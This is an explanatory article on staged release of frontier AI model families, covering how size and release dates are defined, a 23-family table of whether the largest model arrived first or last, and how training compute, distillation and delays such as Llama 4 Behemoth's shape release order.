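# Staged release of frontier AI models, and why the largest model in a family often arrives later

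## What staged release means and what can be staged

Staged release means making an AI model, or a family of related models, available in planned steps instead of to everyone at once. A developer may release a small model months before a large one, let a few chosen organisations use a model before the public can, or open a model to everyone while blocking some uses of it. The practice became widely known in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic staged the release of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability so far. Their stated reasons included testing safeguards, a US government request and limited computing capacity.

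Developers, customers and regulators do not always mean the same thing by the "largest" model in a family or by its "release" date. Whether the largest model arrives last, as many people expect, depends partly on how these terms are defined.

### Families, sizes and versions

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer presents as a single generation. In its V4 family, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro and 284 billion for V4-Flash. Larger models generally store more knowledge and cost more to run. DeepSeek says Flash performs about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks when it is given more processing time, but slightly worse on factual knowledge and on the most complex tasks that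 a model carries out as an agent.

DeepSeek also gives the number of active parameters in each model, which is 49 billion for Pro and 13 billion for Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the design with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of Mixtral has eight experts, and a small component, the router, picks two of them for every token. The model has 47 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only about 13 billion. The six idle experts account for the difference, at a little under 6 billion parameters each. Computation scales with the active count, while memory scales with the total, because every expert has to be loaded. So V4-Pro needs between five and six times the memory of V4-Flash but a little under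 four times the computation per token. The "largest" model in a family is normally the one with the most total parameters.

Many developers keep both numbers secret, and outsiders cannot estimate them with much precision. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a model's minimum size by finding the largest ordinary model of known size that it significantly outperforms at recalling well-known text. On 16 mixture-of-experts models with published parameter counts, the estimated minimum never exceeded the true size, but it could be far too low. For one model with a trillion parameters, it was 111 billion. When sizes are secret, "the largest model" can only mean the one that the developer places at the top of its range. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna as three "model sizes"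 and gives their prices, from $30 per million output tokens for Sol down to $6 for Luna, but no parameter counts. Sol is probably the largest, but its higher price could also reflect longer training or stronger demand, so the ranking rests on OpenAI's description rather than on measured size.

A new size adds a member to a model family, while a new version updates an existing member, usually through further training. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and the official version, V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August. V4-Flash also came out on 24 April, so mistaking the August version for V4-Pro's first release would make V4-Pro look almost four months later than V4-Flash. OpenAI's names can cause a similar mistake. The number in "GPT-5.6" identifies the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that can advance on their own schedules.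 If OpenAI updated Luna before Sol, the largest model would seem to be a generation behind, even though OpenAI had not withheld anything.

California and the European Commission draw the line between a version and a new model in different places. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models as reproduced by the AGORA database, requires a developer to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It leaves each large developer to explain how it decides what is substantial. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, points out that under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the original provider never produces a new model. According to a passage of the guidelines quoted by the trade site PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the long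 first phase of training.

### Size, users and uses

A stage is a period in which the available model sizes, the people who may use them and the permitted uses all stay the same. The next stage begins when the developer changes any of these.

A developer can stage a release by size, releasing the models in a family one after another, as OpenAI did with the four GPT-2 models over nine months. It can stage by user group, giving more people access over time, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it offered all three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners before everyone else. It can also stage by permitted use, allowing some uses and withholding others, as Anthropic did the same month with Claude Fable 5, which the public could use for most work but not for advanced cybersecurity tasks.

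Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows why use needs its own category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the models' tests and safeguards, describes them as configurations of one model with the same weights (for practical purposes, the same parameters). Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests in risky fields. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of those blocks lifted, and at launch only a small group of vetted partners could use it. The public and the partners received a model of the same size on the same day but could do different things with it, so a table of model sizes and launch dates would not show the staging.

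*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of safety measures, also lists gradually widening access and restricting use as separate measures. It adds a staged release of weights, in which the developer first runs the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later. The developer cannot reverse that last step, unlike the others. A company can cut off a customer or tighten a filter on a model it hosts, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or enforce limits on how they use it.

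A developer can also narrow access to a hosted model at a later stage. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included the model in its subscription plans until 22 June. It planned to charge separately for the model after that, until it had enough computing capacity to return the model to the plans.

### The range of release options

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, studied systems made public between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the ways of releasing them into six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

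| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model on their own machines, if those are powerful enough | Meta's OPT-175B |
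| Fully open | Run the model and inspect its training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another. Further down the table, outsiders have more scope for audits and research, and the developer has less control over misuse. Size and openness were already linked before limited previews became common. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to stay closed.

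The term "open source" covers only the most open kinds of release, and people use it loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people apply it both to fully open systems and to models that anyone can download but whose developer withholds other components, such as training data.

Staged release fits poorly among the six levels because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe the access available at a given point. GPT-2 ended up downloadable, and Solaiman classes it as staged only because of how its release began. The image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to move from hosted to downloadable in 2022, but someone leaked its weights 12 days after the hosted release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, avoids this problem by defining staged release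 as access that widens gradually to more people, with auditors and expert testers often getting access before the public.

Solaiman also describes gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. By definition, a fully open system cannot be gated. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a programme that checks users' identity and trustworthiness and can give security researchers more capable or more permissive models than others receive. Trusted access varies what a model will do according to who is asking, which the six levels do not capture. It is also separate from early access. OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* told members of the cyber programme that membership did not admit them to the GPT-5.6 preview.

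The timing of staged release has also changed. In Solaiman's account, a staged release unfolds over a period fixed beforehand. OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview without announcing a date for general availability, promising only wider access in the coming weeks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still builds on the older scheme, but proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead of developers. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that people need money, hardware and skill to use a model, as well as permission. Most people with a laptop, for example, cannot run a trillion-parameter model even if anyone may download it.

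### The dates in a model's release

Six dates matter for deciding which model came first. End of training is the day the developer has the final parameters of the version it will ship. First internal use is the day its staff begin working with the model, which can come before training ends because developers save snapshots of the model along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, records that an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered the model only to selected partners. OpenAI also began using its later model GPT-6 Astra internally weeks before launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*.

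The announcement is the day the developer publicly presents the model. First outside use is the day somebody outside the company first uses the model for their own purposes, which may be a different day. Testing does not count, so outside testers may have had the model earlier. Under California's law, a developer likewise does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. The boundary can blur in practice, because companies with early access often try a model on their own work and call it testing.

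General availability begins when any customer in a supported country can use the model on ordinary terms. For GPT-5.6, this seems to have happened on 9 July 2026, 13 days after the limited preview began. That date appears in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. General availability can also be interrupted. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after launch and later restored it. The last date is the publication of weights, when anyone can download the model's parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic never publish the weights of most of their models, whereas DeepSeek published the V4 weights on the day it announced the family.

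Official documents do not settle which of these is "the release date". California requires developers to state one in the transparency report but does not define it. In European law, the relevant event is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as first availability in the European Union by any route. That can include internal use, if the developer needs the model to provide a service to others, so the legal date may fall before any customer has used the model directly. A single page from the chip maker NVIDIA lists two release dates for V4-Pro-0813, 13 August 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 August on NVIDIA's own service.

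An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a developer trains a model family named Heron in 2027. It finishes Heron Large first, then trains Heron Small partly on Large's outputs, a technique known as distillation. It announces both on the same day but limits Large to thirty companies for the first eight weeks of outside use.

| Event | Heron Small | Heron Large |
|---|---|---|
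| First internal use | 1 March | 12 January |
| End of training | 19 March | 5 February |
| Announcement | 14 April | 14 April |
| First outside use | 14 April | 21 April |
| General availability | 14 April | 16 June |
| Publication of weights | 1 September | Never |

A newspaper would give 14 April as the release date of Heron Large, one of the thirty companies would say 21 April, and an ordinary customer would say 16 June. The developer's engineers had been using the model since 12 January, 155 days before ordinary customers could. The order of the two models also depends on which date is used. Large was ready six weeks before Small, was announced with it, and reached general availability nine weeks after it. General availability is the relevant date for choosing a product, while first internal use, which came earlier for Large than for Small, is the relevant date for judging how far a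 developer's private capabilities are ahead of what the public can use.

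## How often the largest model in a family arrives last

Of 23 model families that American and Chinese developers launched between July 2023 and November 2026, only five had their largest model arrive last. In eight families the largest model reached the public before the smallest, and in six the two arrived on the same day. In the other four, the largest model never became generally available.

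### The counting rule

A family here means the models that share a version number, plus any that the developer said at launch were still to come. Llama 3.1 405B therefore belongs with Llama 3, because Meta said in April 2024 that it was still training a model with more than 400 billion parameters. Models built only for images, speech or other special purposes do not count. The largest model is the one with the highest published parameter count or, where sizes are secret, the one the developer ranks highest.

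The gap is the time from the smallest model's general availability to the largest model's. An open-weight model counts as generally available from the day anyone could download it. If neither model left preview, the gap is the time between the days their previews opened to the public. "Never" covers models that the developer announced but did not release, and models that stayed in preview while a smaller one reached general availability.

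Most of the Gemini dates come from Google's (2026) release log for the Gemini API, which lists previews, general releases and shutdowns. For most older models from other developers, the table gives widely reported launch dates. A date without brackets means that the announcement, first outside use and general availability all fell on that day. Brackets show any earlier dates.

| Family | Smallest member | Largest member | When the largest came |
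|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest first** | | | |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 13 March 2024 (announced 4 March) | Opus: 4 March 2024 | 9 days earlier |
| DeepSeek-V2 | V2-Lite: 16 May 2024 | V2: 6 May 2024 | 10 days earlier |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini: 18 July 2024 | GPT-4o: 13 May 2024 | 66 days earlier |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash-8B: 3 October 2024 (announced and first used 27 August) | Pro: 23 May 2024 (announced and first used 15 February) | 133 days earlier |
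| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 22 July 2025 (announced and first used 17 June) | Pro: 17 June 2025 (announced and first used 25 March) | 35 days earlier |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: preview only, from 17 December 2025 | Pro: preview only, from 18 November 2025 | 29 days earlier |
| Claude 5 | Opus 5: later in 2026 | Fable 5: 9 June 2026 | Earlier |
| Gemini 4 | Hydrogen: 12 November 2026 | Carbon: 10 November 2026 (announced 28 October) | 2 days earlier |
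| **Same day** | | | |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 18 July 2023 | 70B: 18 July 2023 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 nano: 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1: 14 April 2025 | Same day |
| Claude 4 | Sonnet 4: 22 May 2025 | Opus 4: 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano: 7 August 2025 | GPT-5: 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| DeepSeek V4 | V4-Flash: 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro: 24 April 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 | Luna: 9 July 2026 (announced and first used 26 June) | Sol: 9 July 2026 (announced and first used 26 June) | Same day |
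| **Largest last** | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 | Nano: 6 December 2023 | Ultra: 8 February 2024 (announced 6 December 2023) | 64 days later |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 18 April 2024 | 405B: 23 July 2024 (announced 18 April) | 96 days later |
| o3 (OpenAI) | o3-mini: 31 January 2025 (announced 20 December 2024) | o3: 16 April 2025 (announced 20 December 2024) | 75 days later |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B: 29 April 2025 | Max: 24 September 2025 (announced and first used 5 September) | 148 days later |
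| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 15 October 2025 | Opus: 24 November 2025 | 40 days later |
| **Never** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku: 4 November 2024 (announced 20 June) | Opus: announced 20 June 2024 | Never |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite: 25 February 2025 (announced and first used 5 February) | Pro: preview only, from 5 February 2025 | Never |
| Llama 4 | Scout: 5 April 2025 | Behemoth: announced 5 April 2025 | Never |
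| Gemini 3.1 | Flash-Lite: 7 May 2026 (announced and first used 3 March) | Pro: preview only, from 19 February 2026 | Not by October 2026 |

Every developer with several families in the table varied its release order. Anthropic's five families include all four outcomes, and Meta's three families each had a different one. OpenAI released its smallest and largest models on the same day in three of its five families, and Google released the largest first in four of its seven. Releasing the largest model last also seems to have become rarer. No family in the table after Claude 4.5 has its largest model last, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained a preview.

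In three of the five families where the largest model came last, the developer announced it on the same day as the smallest. Google presented Gemini Ultra alongside Nano, OpenAI presented o3 alongside o3-mini, and Meta mentioned its 400-billion-parameter model when it released the 8B. The public therefore knew about these models two to four months before it could use them, which may help explain why people remember the largest model as the late one.

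### Gemini 1.0 and Claude 4.5

Google announced three sizes of Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023. That day, Nano, the smallest, became available on the Pixel 8 Pro phone, and Pro, the middle model, became available in Google's chatbot Bard. Developers got API access to Pro a week later. Google released Ultra, the largest, to the public on 8 February 2024, 64 days after the announcement, as part of a paid chatbot subscription called Gemini Advanced.

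The 64-day figure applies to people who used the chatbot. Google's log for the Gemini API lists no release of Ultra, so a programmer who relied on that service would count the largest Gemini 1.0 model as never released.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new flagship Claude Opus 4.5 model* (2025) describes Sonnet and Haiku as the midrange and entry-level alternatives to Opus. The two common ways of stating the gap give different results, because Opus arrived 56 days after the first model in the family and 40 days after the second.

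Anthropic's customers could still use a large model during those weeks, Opus 4.1 from August. They were waiting for Opus 4.5, the largest model of the new generation, which was only somewhat better than the mid-sized model released on 29 September. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 152 on a capability measure that combines many benchmark results. The mid-sized model scores 148.

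### Previews that never became general releases

Two of the four "never" cases are stronger than the others. Nobody outside Anthropic could use Claude 3.5 Opus, and nobody outside Meta could use Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced while still training it. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were open to any developer who accepted a preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview around the start of October 2026, according to the title of a developer blog post, *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*.

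Customers can expect that a model labelled as a preview may not last. On 26 February 2026, Google gave 11 days' notice that it would shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview. But a generally available model may also be replaced quickly. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026. On 1 December it announced that, from 15 December, it would send all requests for Argon to the newer Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's log.

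If first outside use decided the order instead of general availability, both Gemini families would leave the "never" group. Gemini 2.0 Pro opened to outside users on the same day as Flash-Lite, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 12 days before its Flash-Lite. The largest model would still arrive last in five families. It would arrive first in nine, on the same day in seven and never in two.

### Secret sizes and misleading prices

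Only six of the 23 families have published sizes for both their smallest and largest members: the three Llama families, the two DeepSeek families and Qwen3, although Alibaba says only that Qwen3's Max model has more than a trillion parameters. The largest model came out first in one of these six families, on the same day as the others in two, and last in two. In the remaining family, it was never released. For the other 17 families, the ranking by size depends on the developer's own description of its range.

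Price, which outsiders often use as a stand-in for size, can be misleading, as with Gemini 4. In a post reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google calls Carbon its strongest model, presents Hydrogen as the fast model for everyday coding and places Neon between them, but the prices did not always follow that order.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
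| Hydrogen, from 12 November | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Neon, from 18 November | $3 | $15 |
| Carbon, until 30 November | $2 | $10 |
| Carbon, from 1 December | $4 | $20 |

Carbon's introductory price made it cheaper than Neon for almost two weeks. Ranking the models by price on 20 November would have made Neon look like the largest. Neon came out six days after Hydrogen, so Gemini 4 would have counted as a family whose largest model arrived last. In December, Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* listed Carbon at its full price, and the same method would have shown the largest model arriving first, although only Carbon's price had changed.

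Prices also change between generations. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it cut the price of Opus from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, according to Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*. Opus may have become smaller, but Anthropic could also have found a cheaper way to run it or accepted a lower profit, so the two-thirds price cut is not a reliable measure of a change in size.

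Google, by contrast, raised the price of Flash, its cheaper tier. ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a price tracker, listed Gemini 3 Flash at $0.50 for input and $3 for output in August 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 and $9. The newer Flash cost three times as much as the older one and three-quarters as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the tier's name nor its price shows whether Google made the model larger.

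A developer's ranking by capability has a different weakness, because a model can become stronger without becoming larger. When Google released Argon in October 2026, it called it its most capable model. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Carbon as the most capable instead. Google charges the same for both and warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks. Carbon might therefore be the same size as Argon but trained further. If so, Gemini 4's largest size reached general availability on 13 October, 30 days before Hydrogen rather than two days before.

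The highest tier in a model range can also change. Opus was Anthropic's highest tier from Claude 3 to Claude 4.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it planned a new class of model above Opus, and Fable 5 followed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* then presented Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price. Someone who still assumed Opus was the largest Claude would conclude that the largest Claude 5 model came second. The Claude 5 row is weaker evidence than the other rows because it compares only these two neighbouring tiers, and an earlier release from a cheaper tier would change the result.

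### How the choice of families changes the count

Llama 3 can fit three of the four categories, depending on which models count as part of the family. If only the 3.1 models count, Meta released the 8B, 70B and 405B on the same day. If the original Llama 3 models also count, the 405B came 96 days after them. If Llama 3.2 counts too, the smallest member is a one-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 25 September 2024, 64 days after the 405B.

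Qwen3 raises a similar problem because Alibaba published the weights of the first models together, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, but released the much larger Max later and only as a hosted service. A count limited to downloadable models would put Qwen3 under "same day". If both Qwen3 and Llama 3 were in that group, only three of the 23 families would have their largest model last. Counting every "never" as a very late arrival would instead raise the number to nine, which is still a minority.

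Two recent families do not fit the rule well enough to count. Google Cloud described 3.5 Flash as the start of the Gemini 3.5 series, and Google released a smaller Flash-Lite 63 days later. The API log up to mid-October 2026 lists no 3.5 Pro. Either 3.5 Flash is the largest model in the series and came first, or Google intended a Pro that it had not yet released.

GPT-6 is difficult to classify because its smaller models are hard to distinguish from updates. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* appeared on 1 September 2026. Schenck (2026) noted in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that GPT-6.1 Sol was out by the end of that month. But GPT-6.1 is a later version, so its release date cannot show whether the first GPT-6 models arrived smallest first.

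The 23 families are also not a random sample. They come from well-known developers whose launches drew enough attention for the release dates to be clear, and the rule excludes models released on their own, such as OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5. The families cover only a small part of what developers released. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, counts 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

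The same GovAI report shows that a release gap can depend on the country and the product. Claude 3 Opus reached users of Anthropic's web app in the European Union 71 days later than users in the United States. European developers got it through the API on the same day as American developers.

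## Deciding which size to finish training first

The release order of a family's models depends partly on when each one finishes training. A larger model takes longer to train on the same chips and text. A developer can offset this by giving the larger model more chips, or it can train the largest model early and use it to train smaller ones. Even then, a smaller model can be released first. Meta, for example, released a smaller model that it had trained using Llama 4 Behemoth, but never released Behemoth itself.

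### Training compute and training time

A simple rule estimates how much arithmetic it takes to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for that token count.

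The rule closely fits the training figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the paper lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs and the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³. A larger model does not always need more compute. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has only 70 billion, but Chinchilla took slightly more compute to train (5.63 × 10²³ FLOPs against 5.46 × 10²³) because DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text.

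If a developer trains every model in a family on about the same amount of text, compute rises in proportion to model size. Meta did this with Llama 3.1. The model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, a page of specifications, lists about 15 trillion training tokens for each of the three sizes. It also lists the GPU-hours for each, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model.

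| Model | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOPs) | GPU-hours | Days on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 80.3 |

The compute for the 405B matches the figure in Meta's paper. The last column divides the GPU-hours by 16,000 chips and then by 24 hours. Meta used up to about 16,000 chips for the 405B, but the other two rows use that number only for comparison.

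The 405B model needed 53 times as much compute as the 8B model by the rule, but it used only 21 times as many GPU-hours. The rule leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens, which is a larger share of the total in a small model. Small models may also use each chip less efficiently. The rule is therefore better suited to predicting which model will take longer to train than to setting a schedule.

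Meta also trained its small models for much longer than it had to. Trial runs on models of up to 16 billion parameters suggested that the best use of its compute budget was a 402-billion-parameter model trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The 8B received almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. At the 405B's ratio, it would have needed only about a fiftieth of the training. The extra training makes a small model better without making it more expensive to run, but the model takes longer to finish.

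If a developer with a single cluster of 16,000 chips trained the Llama models one at a time, from smallest to largest, the 8B would be ready after about 4 days, the 70B after 22 and the 405B after 102. In the opposite order, the 405B would be ready after about 80 days, the 70B after 99 and the 8B after 102. Training the largest first would finish the 405B about three weeks sooner but delay the 8B by more than three months.

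A developer with more chips can avoid the choice by training all the sizes at once. If each model's GPU-hours stayed the same, about 3,600 chips would finish the 70B in 80 days, and about 760 would finish the 8B in the same time. Including the chips for the 405B, about 20,400 could finish all three models on the same day. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models on clusters with different network equipment from the 405B's, so their training did not need to wait for the same machines.

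### What shortens and lengthens the wait

Training time is roughly the compute divided by the number of chips and the speed of each chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts 8 operations per parameter per training token instead of 6, to account for software that repeats some calculations to save memory. Meta's 405B model should have taken 67 days to train, using the factor of 6 and the speed in Meta's paper, 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 chips. Meta's GPU-hours imply about 80 days. Restarts after failures and slower work on long documents could explain much of the difference.

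Training speeds up almost in proportion to the number of chips. In an NVIDIA benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, the time to train on a trillion tokens fell from 61.67 days to 31.12 and then to 15.70. The chips' efficiency barely changed, so most of the gain must have come from using more of them. Meta lost a little more efficiency when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. Each chip slowed from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast.

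Larger and faster clusters have kept training times from growing as quickly as compute. The 65-billion-parameter model in Meta's first LLaMA family took about 21 days to train on 2,048 older chips. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 69 times as much compute but about four times as many days.

Large clusters also fail more often. During 54 days of training the 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Because all the chips work in step, a single failure can force the whole job to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 760 chips would stop unexpectedly about once every three days.

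After pre-training, the developer post-trains the model, teaching it to follow instructions and improving particular skills. Extra chips help less at this stage when people are part of the process. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training and collected new human ratings of the model's answers in each. Reinforcement learning adds more time. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A large model takes longer to produce each attempt, and the developer has to decide when further training is no longer worthwhile.

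Methods that worked on small models may also fail on a much larger one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the size of Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion total parameters, forced the company to "completely overhaul" its post-training. Meta discarded 95% of its example answers for Behemoth, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt its reinforcement learning software. The new software made training about ten times as efficient as in earlier generations, but Meta had to build it before finishing Behemoth.

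### How distillation affects the order

Distillation gives a developer a reason to start with the largest model. It usually works as follows:

1. The developer trains a large model, the teacher, until it predicts text well.
2. It runs training text through the teacher and records the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token.
3. A smaller model, the student, predicts the next token in the same text.
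4. The training software compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

For the phrase "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training shows a student model only that the next word was "Canberra". In distillation, a teacher model might assign a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney", 2% to "Melbourne" and almost none to "purple", so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. In a simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes complete answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text.

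The teacher must be capable before the student learns from it, because the student copies its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Early in training, a large model's predictions are almost random, and a student would learn less from them than from the text itself. Once the teacher predicts well, the student can start learning from it, even while the developer is still improving it.

The student can then finish before the teacher because training it takes much less compute. Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters to Behemoth's 288 billion, so training it takes about a seventeenth of the compute per token. Producing the teacher's probabilities can take more compute than training the student. Processing a token without training on it takes two of the six operations in the rule, so running a finished Behemoth over all its training text again would take about a third of its original training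 compute. Meta reduced this extra computation with what it calls codistillation. Meta's description suggests that it reused predictions Behemoth was already making during pre-training and ran the model separately only for new text.

### Students of unreleased models

Maverick is the clearest case of a student released before its teacher, Behemoth. In the opening summary of its announcement, Meta also credits Behemoth with improving Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, but in the technical description it mentions codistillation only for Maverick.

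The small model can also learn from a teacher model that is already public. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, Meta trained that model partly on the logits (the scores behind a model's probabilities) of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Meta had released both teachers two months before Llama 3.2 1B.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes a rumour that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from text written by the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in Sonnet's training. He dated that training to nine to twelve months earlier, before Sonnet's first release in June 2024, so his denial may not cover the updated Sonnet of October 2024. A small model's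 strength is unreliable evidence that a larger, unreleased model helped train it, since better data or longer training can have the same effect.

Meta gave a different reason for releasing a small model first. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls the first model in the Muse series "small and fast by design" and says that each generation tests the company's methods before Meta builds something bigger. By that account, Muse Spark came first to test the training process, and there was probably no larger Muse model for it to learn from.

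"Small" is relative here. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, a later release in the Spark line, has 816 billion total parameters, of which 42 billion are active. It has twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a tenth as much computation per token.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta wrote that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. It said it was not yet releasing the model because training had not finished. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta never publicly committed to a release date.

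In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Meta had moved the release of Behemoth from April to June and then to the autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, which summarises the same report, adds that engineers were struggling to improve the model much. Some staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a public release.

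The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal test results. Slashdot's summary of the article, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, says the Behemoth teams stopped running new tests after Meta announced its new superintelligence lab. Senior members of the lab had also discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, whose weights Meta would not publish.

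A Meta spokesperson did not confirm this. In a reply reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, the spokesperson said Meta still planned to release leading open models but had never released everything it developed. By August, the team led by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to another New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

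Meta's training figures also suggest that size alone did not cause the delay. If Meta trained Behemoth, with its 288 billion active parameters, on the full 30 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The discussion post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* reaches the same estimate and notes that this is only about 30% more than Llama 3.1 405B needed. At the speed Meta reported, 390 trillion operations per second on each of 32,000 chips, pre-training would take about 48 days without interruptions.

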